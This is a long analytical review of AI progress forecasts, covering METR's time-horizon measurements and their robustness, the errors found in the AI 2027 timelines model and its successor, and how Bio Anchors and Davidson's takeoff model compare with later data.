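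About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, so a developer could in principle train on them. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most systems, but lowers it by 40% for Opus 4.6, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from a few long machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.5 had completed four of these in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 completed the same four in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR believes the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is generally good at this kind of optimisation problem. If METR is right, the 12-hour estimate needs no correction, although it depends heavily on a few tasks.

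Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of its experts' guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of systems strong enough to complete those tasks. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that the horizon should be around 30% lower, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. In a simpler test, METR capped all task lengths at 8 hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

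Several of these choices can be combined. When METR adjusted for noise and used only private tasks, its time horizon estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes across four different curves. These estimates are less than half the headline figure and roughly at the lower end of its confidence interval.

Other reasonable choices raise the horizons. METR ignores attempts in which a person failed, though a failure after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than six hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) counted the failures and got horizons 28% to 47% higher. METR ignores these attempts on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

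These problems most affect the estimates for the newest systems, which are the least certain and usually the ones forecasters care about most. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so a system that completes most of the long tasks leaves very few failures from which to estimate where the curve crosses 50%. The estimate then depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape. Older systems have plenty of tasks on both sides of the horizon, and most of the tests changed their estimates little.

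### Outside criticism and METR's replies

Critics had complained about the shortage of long tasks before METR found its mistake. *How to game the METR plot* argued that people were drawing large conclusions from 14 tasks. It gave the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but received a horizon of 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the logistic curve. One commenter replied that calculating time horizons does not depend on the logistic curve. METR's later tests suggest that the choice of curve can matter, since using other curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35%.

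METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Most new horizons fell within the old confidence intervals, but *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* noted that the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Over six doublings, that brings a forecast forward by almost seven months. METR had also changed its testing software and re-measured only 14 of 33 systems, so the new tasks may not explain the whole difference. Even so, this ordinary update to the benchmark moved forecasts several times as far as the modelling mistake did.

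The doubling time is more stable when the tasks stay the same. ErnestScribbler treated the human times in several different ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend itself could be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

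Tasks within the suite are not independent either. They fall into 79 families of similar problems, and a system that succeeds at one task in a family is more likely to succeed at the others. METR gives tasks from large families less weight and resamples whole families when it calculates confidence intervals. Repeated attempts at a task also add less information than independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's attempts at a task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

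A more basic objection is that the tasks do not resemble real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* stressed that no model had succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, those closest to real working conditions. METR largely accepts the point. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and developers train their systems on such problems. In METR's reply to critics, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that horizons are 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. The author thinks the slope of the long-run trend matters more than any single horizon.

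In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap with real work by comparing 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at one doubling every four months, compared with the 1.3 months due to the slope penalty. However, the companies' tasks and methods differ from METR's, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. A constant gap would delay automation without changing the pace of progress. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026. If that continues, the trend is also a poor guide to the pace of progress.

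Even a perfect measurement of past horizons would not determine future ones. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of trend to METR's data and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave sharply different forecasts. METR's original paper had found that an exponential trend fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but its data ended in March 2025.

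Equal steps on the chart may not represent equal gains in ability, either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argued in August 2026 that no AI benchmark has a scale on which they do. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the results almost matched METR's chart. METR's trend may therefore be a sound index of ability even where its conversion into human time is doubtful.

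### The measure in late 2026

By May 2026 the suite could no longer reliably measure the most capable AI systems. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new version of the suite for METR, with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

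Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued. AI systems did less well on tasks that require judgement. They designed new evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 20% error in the time horizon shifts a forecast by only 1.2 months. But it is expensive to measure how long people take on tasks of a week or more, and even in the old suite METR had to guess the lengths of its longest tasks more often than those of shorter ones.

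## Outside criticism of the AI 2027 timelines model

The AI 2027 timelines model started from METR's time horizons and added assumptions about how the trend would change. METR's error in the slope could shift a forecast by a month or two, but some of these assumptions shifted it by years. Outsiders found faults in the model within weeks of its publication in April 2025, and the forecasters replaced it before the end of the year. They also published how much most of the corrections changed their forecast dates, so readers can see which errors mattered.

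### The April 2025 model

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget. Forecasters from the firm FutureSearch contributed their own estimates.

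The first method, time horizon extension, projects METR's trend forward until it reaches the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. These were the main inputs, with 80% ranges in brackets:

| Parameter | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 80% success in early 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
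| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | same |
| Chance that doublings speed up | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they stay even | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they slow down | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to become cheap and fast enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | same |
| Lead of companies' internal systems over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | same |

The program drew a random value for each uncertain parameter, calculated an arrival date, and repeated this thousands of times. In each run, it sped up AI progress over time, on the assumption that better AI would do more of the research.

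The second method, benchmarks and gaps, begins with the date when AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for seven remaining gaps, such as handling larger codebases and working without automatic feedback. Lifland's central estimates for the gaps add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 pace of progress. He gave this method more weight than the first.

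Lifland's median was August 2027 with the first method and December 2028 with the second. His overall median, which allowed for factors outside the models, was 2030, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. The scenario's date of 2027 was earlier than all three. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by one of the scenario's authors, suggested reading the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario".

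### A ceiling of 45 months

When a simulation run called for doublings to speed up, the program made each one 10% shorter than the last. If the first takes *T*₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the doublings take *T*₀, (1 − α)*T*₀, (1 − α)²*T*₀ and so on. This is a geometric series, and the first *n* doublings take

> total time = *T*₀ × (1 − (1 − α)^*n*) / α

As *n* grows, (1 − α)^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total cannot exceed *T*₀/α. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and an α of 10%, the limit is 45 months. By then the time horizon is infinite, regardless of where it started or what horizon a superhuman coder needs.

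The table below shows the effect, using Lifland and Jurkovic's figures of 160 hours for a working month and 2,000 hours for a working year. It omits random sampling and the later speed-ups from automated research.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Time if doublings stay even | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months (240 hours) | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
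| 15 minutes | 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years (20,000 hours) | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold for how capable a superhuman coder would have to be is 83 times as high as Jurkovic's. Getting from Jurkovic's threshold to Lifland's takes 29 months if every doubling takes the same time, but only 8 months if each doubling is faster than the last. Despite their disagreement about the threshold, both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this method.

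Peter Johnson, a commenter, pointed out the ceiling to Lifland in the spring of 2025. In June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal derived it in a critique almost as long as the model's write-up. titotal credits the test in the nanosecond row to a Reddit user, who ran the full simulation with that starting horizon. The most likely arrival date stayed in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because more than half of the runs did not use the accelerating curve.

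If AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, their time horizon has to become infinite at some point, so a curve that reaches infinity is not necessarily wrong. The error is that the date when this happens in the model depends only on the current doubling time and α, and not on how far AI still has to go. The program calculated the chosen curve correctly, so this is a specification error.

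Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that the nanosecond test had revealed a fault, but thought it irrelevant to the published forecast because the forecasters had chosen their probabilities for a starting horizon of 15 minutes and never used the model with any other. Lifland similarly said that he had in effect hardcoded the curve to the current horizon. This defence applies to the third row of the table but not to the first two, which start from 15 minutes and still give almost the same date for very different thresholds.

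The April model also kept α fixed at 10%, without a range or much explanation. Other values would have given quite different results:

| Each doubling is shorter by | Ceiling | Time to 240 hours | Time to 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 45 months | 73 months |
| 5% | 90 months | 36 months | 51 months |
| 10% | 45 months | 29 months | 37 months |
| 15% | 30 months | 24 months | 28 months |
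| 20% | 22.5 months | 20 months | 22 months |

METR's data were not enough to determine which value was right, because several kinds of trend fit them about equally well. When titotal fitted the accelerating curve to the data, it gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while a gentler curve with the same number of parameters gave a time horizon of a few months.

### What the first repairs changed

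Lifland revised both methods on 7 May 2025, mostly in response to Johnson. The revision appeared on the website only in June, after titotal had written most of the critique. Lifland and Jurkovic's page lists how many months each change added to Lifland's median date:

| Change | Time horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Account for diminishing returns to research | +13 | +8 |
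| Make accelerating doublings more likely at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Add uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Raise software's starting share from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| Update the projected growth of research staff | 0 | +4 |
| Update the projected growth of compute | 0 | +2 |
| Add uncertainty about α | +1 | +1 |
| All changes together | +18 | +15 |

The rows do not add up exactly because the simulations are random and the estimates are accurate only to within a month or two.

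The best-known flaw, in the accelerating curve, did not have the largest effect on the forecast. The two changes to the curve delayed the first method's median by about six months and left the second method's unchanged. These results may understate the flaw's importance, because the revision kept the geometric series and mainly changed when it begins. In the new version, doublings have a 25% chance of speeding up immediately and, by titotal's reading of the code, about a 90% chance of doing so eventually. titotal saw no evidence for a delayed acceleration. Lifland replied that the argument for acceleration is stronger at long horizons, since going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks.

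Diminishing returns made a bigger difference. In reality, easy improvements run out, and each further gain takes more work. In the April model, however, an AI system that doubled researchers' productivity would double the rate of software progress indefinitely. The model's developers later said they had not realised it made this assumption, which does not produce an obviously absurd result such as an infinite time horizon.

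### Faults in the inputs and the write-up

titotal objected that the 15-minute starting horizon had no uncertainty either, although METR had published error bars for it. Mowshowitz agreed that nearly all the parameters should have been uncertain, but noted that this could move the date in either direction. Leaving out uncertainty is a specification error that mainly makes a forecast too confident.

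One argument for accelerating progress in the AI 2027 timelines forecast supported the opposite conclusion. It relied on the observation that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. OpenAI reportedly held GPT-4 for seven months after its main training run, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one. If two models with those delays were released 24 months apart, their training finished 30 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland and Jurkovic have since marked the argument as mistaken. It was one of several reasons for the 45% or 40% chance of acceleration used as an input to the model, and nobody has estimated how much that input would have changed without it.

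Another problem was a chart on the AI 2027 website that showed a curve bending upwards through METR's data. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The chart left out the two oldest AI systems and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. Above all, the curve did not come from the simulation. Lifland told titotal that the curve was meant to give only a rough sense of the model. He then plotted simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario does, and agreed that the chart did not represent them.

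This reporting error did not affect the forecast dates, but it misled anyone who used the chart to test the model. Kokotajlo, for example, had presented a new AI system's result as weak evidence for the prediction because the result lay close to the chart's curve.

The write-up also described a calculation that the program did not use, in which an S-shaped curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores predicted that AI systems would match the best humans in 2026. The program instead drew dates from ranges the forecasters had chosen by judgement: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologised after finding that a table in the write-up listed the ranges. Lifland accepted that the text should have explained the difference.

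Lifland did not accept titotal's criticism of the curve fit. The timelines model set the upper limit for RE-Bench scores at around 2.0. titotal instead estimated the limit from the data and got a curve that had almost levelled off already, at about 0.5. Lifland pointed out that METR's reference solutions score 1.0, so a limit of 0.5 made no sense. In this case, choosing the limit by judgement gave a better answer than fitting it to the data.

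### A bug that outsiders missed

The largest known mechanical error was in the formula for how much AI speeds up research on the way to a superhuman coder. The program starts from today's speed-up, *m*₀, and ends with the speed-up that a superhuman coder would provide, *m*₁. After a share *p* of the journey, the authors wanted a speed-up of

> 1 + (*m*₀ − 1) × ((*m*₁ − 1) / (*m*₀ − 1))^*p*

The code calculated this instead:

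> *m*₀ × (*m*₁ / *m*₀)^*p*

The AI 2027 timelines program interpolated the speed-up in software progress without first subtracting 1 and then adding it back. With a speed-up of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the program used 3.06. Software accounted for half of progress in the model, and compute, the other half, did not speed up. Overall progress at the halfway point was 2.03 times the 2024 pace instead of 1.43, or about 40% too fast. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the bug in December 2025 and estimated that it had moved the median forecast by about nine months.

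The code had been public since April and was only about 300 lines long. Johnson quoted the faulty line in a comment, and titotal reproduced it as an equation. titotal also noticed that the formula, when run backwards from 2025, implied that progress had sped up by about two-thirds since 2022, whereas Jurkovic thought AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The intended formula can never fall below 1, so it would have implied a much smaller acceleration. titotal concluded that the authors had chosen a bad formula rather than mistyped a better one.

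The write-up described the rate of progress as rising exponentially from its starting value to its final value, and the code implemented that description. An outsider could hardly have known that this was a mistake, because the two matched and only the authors knew they had meant something else.

The authors corrected another mistake in the same month. Lifland had estimated that making a superhuman coder cheap and fast enough would take 6.9 months, but he had combined the cost and speed requirements incorrectly. Better reasoning would have given about 9 months from one set of data and 22 from another.

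No reviewer raised titotal's criticisms before publication. According to the website, hundreds of people had reviewed AI 2027, but Lifland later explained that almost none of those who received the later drafts of the scenario looked at the timelines write-up that came with them. The FutureSearch forecasters did look at it, though he had mainly asked them to estimate parameters. The authors had also put only about 5% as much work into the model as into the scenario.

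### The authors' defence

Lifland replied to titotal on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They conceded the argument about release dates and agreed that the chart was misleading and several passages were unclear. They also agreed that the second method might be better without RE-Bench, but rejected titotal's view that the model was too poor to publish.

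They first argued that such a forecast cannot avoid judgement. Nobody has data on how fast AI progresses once AI does most of the research, but a model that leaves this out in effect assumes that it will make no difference. Lifland thought it better to estimate every important factor and publish the estimates so that critics could challenge them. The forecast had also shown three sets of forecasters' results side by side, making clear that different guesses led to different dates.

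This is a good argument for including such factors, but it also limits how much the model can support its authors' views. Lifland admitted that he had probably tuned the parameters somewhat towards his existing beliefs, though he had tried not to. The results also changed those beliefs, and Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 largely because of the model. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

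Their second argument was that the model was the "least bad" one available. They challenged critics to build a better one, but titotal declined, arguing that any replacement would also be shaky and that people should look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

Mowshowitz defended the model on grounds similar to those its authors gave. He thought titotal was applying the standards of physics to a question that people have to answer anyway, and that most other AI forecasts would fail much faster under the same scrutiny. Someone who ignores a flawed forecast still has to act on some view of the future, usually a less explicit one. Mowshowitz also quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who saw the episode as proof that such work needs traditional peer review, and replied that titotal's critique was the peer review.

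A flawed model can be useful if its user knows roughly how wrong it may be and the decision can tolerate errors of that size. A two-year error hardly matters to someone deciding whether to take the possibility of superhuman coders seriously, but it is serious for someone who gives up a degree or a pension because of the predicted date. titotal worried mainly about people who based life decisions on the model, and in April 2025 they could not have known how large its errors were.

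Lifland and Kokotajlo's third argument was that their core conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, still held. The revised models gave this a probability of roughly 25% to 40%. Lifland thought that even readers who were sure that doublings would not speed up by themselves should put it above 10% if they accepted the rest of the model. He first wrote that the critique would not significantly change their overall median, but later edited his reply to say that it might.

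### The replacement model

On 30 December 2025, the AI Futures Project introduced a new model in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It predicts when AI will be able to replace a company's entire coding staff, how long AI will then take to match the best human researchers at choosing experiments, and how fast it will improve after that. It still uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation requires. But in the new model, research depends on the supply of compute for experiments as well as on labour, and ideas become harder to find.

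The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's central parameters, the April model's first method had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings speed up, or September 2028 if they stay even. The new model predicted December 2031. The authors attributed the difference of almost five years from the January 2027 date to these causes:

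| Cause | Delay | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizons grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years | new evidence |
| Other parameter updates | about 0.4 years | mostly judgement |
| Smaller effect of AI on research before full coding automation | about 2 years | specification errors, the bug and judgement |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year | revised projections |
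| Compute for experiments added as an input | about 1 year | specification error |

Part of the change in the third row comes from diminishing returns, which the original model had ignored, and the rest comes from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The bug accounts for half of the reduction in those estimates, and a less optimistic choice of formula accounts for the other half. Correcting errors therefore accounts for at most about three of the five years. New evidence clearly accounts for only 0.6 years, though it may also have influenced the projections of compute and staff. The authors wrote that better modelling had changed their views more than new data had.

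The announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), first put the delay in this comparison at about three years, then corrected it to three to five years. A further correction in January 2026 moved the new model's dates slightly later.

Whether the April model's errors were decisive depends on the claim. The new model gave a 9% chance of a superhuman coder by a date for which the old model's first method had given about 50%. The errors were decisive for anyone who relied on the old median, even though some of the drop came from new evidence and judgement. They did not overturn the weaker claim that 2027 was possible, as long as a 9% chance counts as serious.

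Lifland's own forecast changed less than his model did. In April 2025 he chose an overall median of 2030, partly to allow for mistakes he had not found. In December the new model's estimate for full coding automation, a slightly easier milestone than a superhuman coder, was late 2030, and he pushed this back to mid-2032 for the same reason. His published median moved by two to three years, compared with five for the model, largely because he had allowed for unknown errors.

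The central disagreement with titotal also remained, because the new model still assumes by default that time horizons eventually become infinite. In April the authors doubted that the argument for this held under METR's definition, but in December it was one of their main reasons for an accelerating curve. Kokotajlo calculated that a plain exponential trend would delay his date for full coding automation by five years, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, however, the exponential trend gave 2030.

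Outsiders have also found the replacement, the AI Futures Model, harder to understand. METR's eight-parameter alternative came from someone who had earlier summarised the AI Futures Model and found it very complex. The simpler model's median of late 2032 somewhat supports a date in the early 2030s, although the two models share much of their structure.

### Back to earlier dates

Within three months, Kokotajlo shortened his forecast again, moving his median for full coding automation to mid-2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. In less than a year, the forecast had moved several years later in the December revision, mostly because of corrections to the model, and then more than a year earlier in this one, which responded more to new measurements.

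In their mid-2026 update, Lifland and colleagues again moved their dates slightly earlier. They also acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, because it is unclear which horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite one does. They therefore added two other ways to estimate the required capability, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on the leading AI company's revenue. They now give the most weight to the programmer speed-up method, because the speed-up needed for full automation is less uncertain and the result depends less on whether the trend accelerates.

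The similar dates from the three approaches are weak evidence, partly because the approaches share a simulation. Lifland had also seen the output of a simplified speed-up model before he chose his parameters for it, although Kokotajlo guessed his without calculating the results.

The same update corrected two further simplifications. The old version calibrated current progress as if AI did not yet speed up research, then added the speed-up to its forecasts. This counted part of the speed-up twice and made the predicted dates too early. The old version also left out the time companies need to retrain their systems with better algorithms, which made the predicted progress after full coding automation too fast.

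Nearly all the errors whose effects the authors described had made AI progress look too fast. Chance could explain some of this, and critics who found the dates implausibly early had a reason to look for such errors. The expectation bias that Grossman warned about would also produce this pattern. The scenario was initially set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median at the time, so a model that gave 2027 would not have seemed suspicious to its writers.

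The pattern does not mean that the current dates are still too early. By the group's own grading, real progress is running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, much closer to AI 2027 than the December model implied. Lifland still moves his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, but by less than in 2025, because the group has tested the new model more thoroughly. The third author, Brendan Halstead, makes a similar allowance. His version of the model gives a 70% chance of full coding automation by January 2030, which he lowers to 60%.

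## Older AI forecasts compared with what happened

Outsiders and the forecasters themselves found the faults in the AI 2027 timelines model by studying the model. With older forecasts, forecasters can also compare the assumptions with later data. Few quantitative AI forecasts are old enough for this, and the best-known ones build on one another, so an error in one tends to reappear in the next. The event they tried to date has not happened yet, so it is too early to say that a forecast that pointed to the 2050s was wrong, though some of its inputs were clearly wrong.

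### How Bio Anchors worked

Ajeya Cotra wrote Bio Anchors in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded work on AI risk. It forecast when someone could first afford to train "transformative AI", AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains, Cotra began with the amount of computation a human brain does and estimated how much training a comparable neural network would need with 2020 methods. She then projected how better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending would make that much training possible.

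Nobody knew which biological quantity was the right comparison, so Cotra used six and weighted them. The weights below come from Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). The other figures are Cotra's assumptions as quoted in Eliezer Yudkowsky's discussion thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025).

| Anchor | Weight | Operations needed in 2020 | Need halves every | Operations needed by 2100 |
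|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 10^26 |
| Neural network, short tasks | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 × 10^30 |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 × 10^31 |
| Neural network, long tasks | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 10^36 |

Cotra left 10% of the probability outside the six anchors. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history, and the genome anchor links the size of the network to the size of the human genome. The three neural-network anchors differ in how long the tasks the AI must learn are, from seconds to years.

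In 2020 the most advanced language model, GPT-3, had taken about 10^23 operations to train. Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor required 3 × 10^34 operations, almost 12 orders of magnitude more. Her median date for closing that gap was in the early 2050s.

### Growth that was faster than expected

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander, who also co-wrote AI 2027, examined what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecasts from six years earlier. He relied on John Crox's comparison of the forecast growth rates with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had been nearly right about spending and the price of computation. She had ignored the lengthening of training runs, which made a small difference. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year, while Epoch estimated 200%, or a tripling. By Alexander's account, effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead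 of the expected 3.6-fold.

Bio Anchors' forecast of training spending was impressive. A commenter in Yudkowsky's thread recalls that it predicted billion-dollar training runs in 2025, whereas a panel of forecasters with excellent records predicted in 2022 that the largest run of 2024 would cost $35 million. Epoch AI later estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost about $400 million.

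At a constant growth rate, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes this long to close:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

The 2.5 in the first row is the growth rate in the original version of Tom Davidson's takeoff model, a successor to Bio Anchors, according to Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). Alexander uses 3.6 for both the measured growth in physical compute and the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson had expected, and one of these may be a slip. Growth of 2.5-fold gives roughly the date Cotra published, while 3.6-fold growth would have given one about ten years earlier. The comparison is rough because growth in her model was not constant.

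If the figure of 2.5 is right, the model underestimated growth in both physical compute and algorithms. Crox's list of the model's settings implies that Davidson expected physical compute to double each year and algorithms to improve by about 25%. Epoch's figures were a four- to fivefold increase for physical compute and a threefold improvement for algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, which suits compound growth, algorithms account for a little over half of the shortfall and physical compute for the rest.

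### Where the date of 2030 comes from

Davidson's model, published in 2023, added the feedback that Bio Anchors lacked. Its main estimate, according to Open Philanthropy's summary, is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Davidson notes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that including the work of partly capable AI shortens timelines. Alexander says this moves the forecast from 2053 to 2043, and Crox says the original model predicted full automation of the economy by about 2040.

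Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. Crox's own account is different:

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |
| Average after allowing for slowdowns and other scenarios | 2030 |

The lower requirement is a separate correction with much weaker evidence behind it. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Extrapolating from that figure cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, a factor of 5,000. Crox concedes that the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence and calls this change the more debatable of the two. Measured growth rates account for about half of the move to 2030. Alexander's summary contains a reporting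 error that makes the corrected model look better supported than it is.

Alexander is also reassured that 2030 matches what people in the field now expect. This is weak confirmation, because current opinion and the updated model are based on the same trends. Crox's aggressive scenario, in which AI automates every task by the end of 2026, will almost certainly turn out to be wrong.

### An error or bad luck

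Cotra had warned readers that, of the four main components of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, and the computation required had halved about every 16 months. The only other systematic study she knew of mostly predated modern machine learning.

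If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 16 months, efficiency grows 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three and a half years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative AI that nobody has built. She added that readers might reasonably adjust towards faster progress instead.

If expected growth was 3.6-fold a year, closing the gap takes 22 years. Replacing only Cotra's algorithmic rate with the 68% from her source shortens that to 18 years, and replacing it with 200% shortens it to 13. Her adjustment thus accounts for about four of the nine years, and the source accounts for the other five. Alexander says the source's rate was too low because image classification was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the improvements. Later research found that measured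 progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

Given the evidence available in 2020, the five years were mostly bad luck rather than an input error. The four years are harder to excuse because the adjustment moved an input with a compounding effect away from the only good measurement. Cotra gave reasons for the adjustment but made it after little research.

Her limits on total progress have held up no better than her rate. For the anchor with short tasks, she allowed algorithms to improve only about 30-fold by 2100. Tripling every year since 2020 would already have produced a 700-fold improvement. The limits may also have made the rate seem less important than it is. In Yudkowsky's 2021 critique of Bio Anchors, written as a dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy says that the model is not very sensitive to algorithmic progress. The most heavily weighted anchor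 limits progress to 1,000-fold. Halving the requirement every two years reaches that limit in 20 years, and faster progress cannot go beyond it. Anyone who tested the model by changing only the rate would therefore have seen much less effect by 2050 than without the limit.

Cotra's rate was too low, but it is not settled that 200% is the right one. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Even the 16-fold rate, combined with 3.6-fold growth in physical compute, would have closed Cotra's gap by the end of 2026. Since transformative AI has not arrived, either this quantity cannot simply be put into her formula or the gap was larger than she thought. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes the exponential trend altogether, arguing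 that many efficiency gains have a ceiling and that others come from better data.

### Rival diagnoses

The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that Bio Anchors, for all its complexity, rested on the assumption that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would continue. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about chips but right that a model that looks complicated can depend on one or two numbers. Nostalgebraist mentioned the weak basis for the algorithmic forecast only in passing, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things".

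Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought Bio Anchors should have used distributions that change over time, rather than single values, for the rates at which chips and algorithms improve. The single values made the forecast overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. If Cotra had treated the three growth rates in the table above as equally likely, her median would still have been in the 2040s, but she would have given the early 2030s a one-in-three chance.

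Ranges help only if they are wide enough. Hobbhahn's best guess in 2022 was that algorithms halved the required compute every 1.3 to 1.6 years, or 54% to 70% growth a year, still far below 200%. He nevertheless got a median of 2036, partly because he cut the computation that an AI needs relative to a brain about 30-fold and reduced the combined weight of the genome and evolution anchors from 20% to 4%. The only change he made that pushed the date later was to assume slower improvement in chips, and he withdrew that change in 2023 after realising that his data ignored the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips use.

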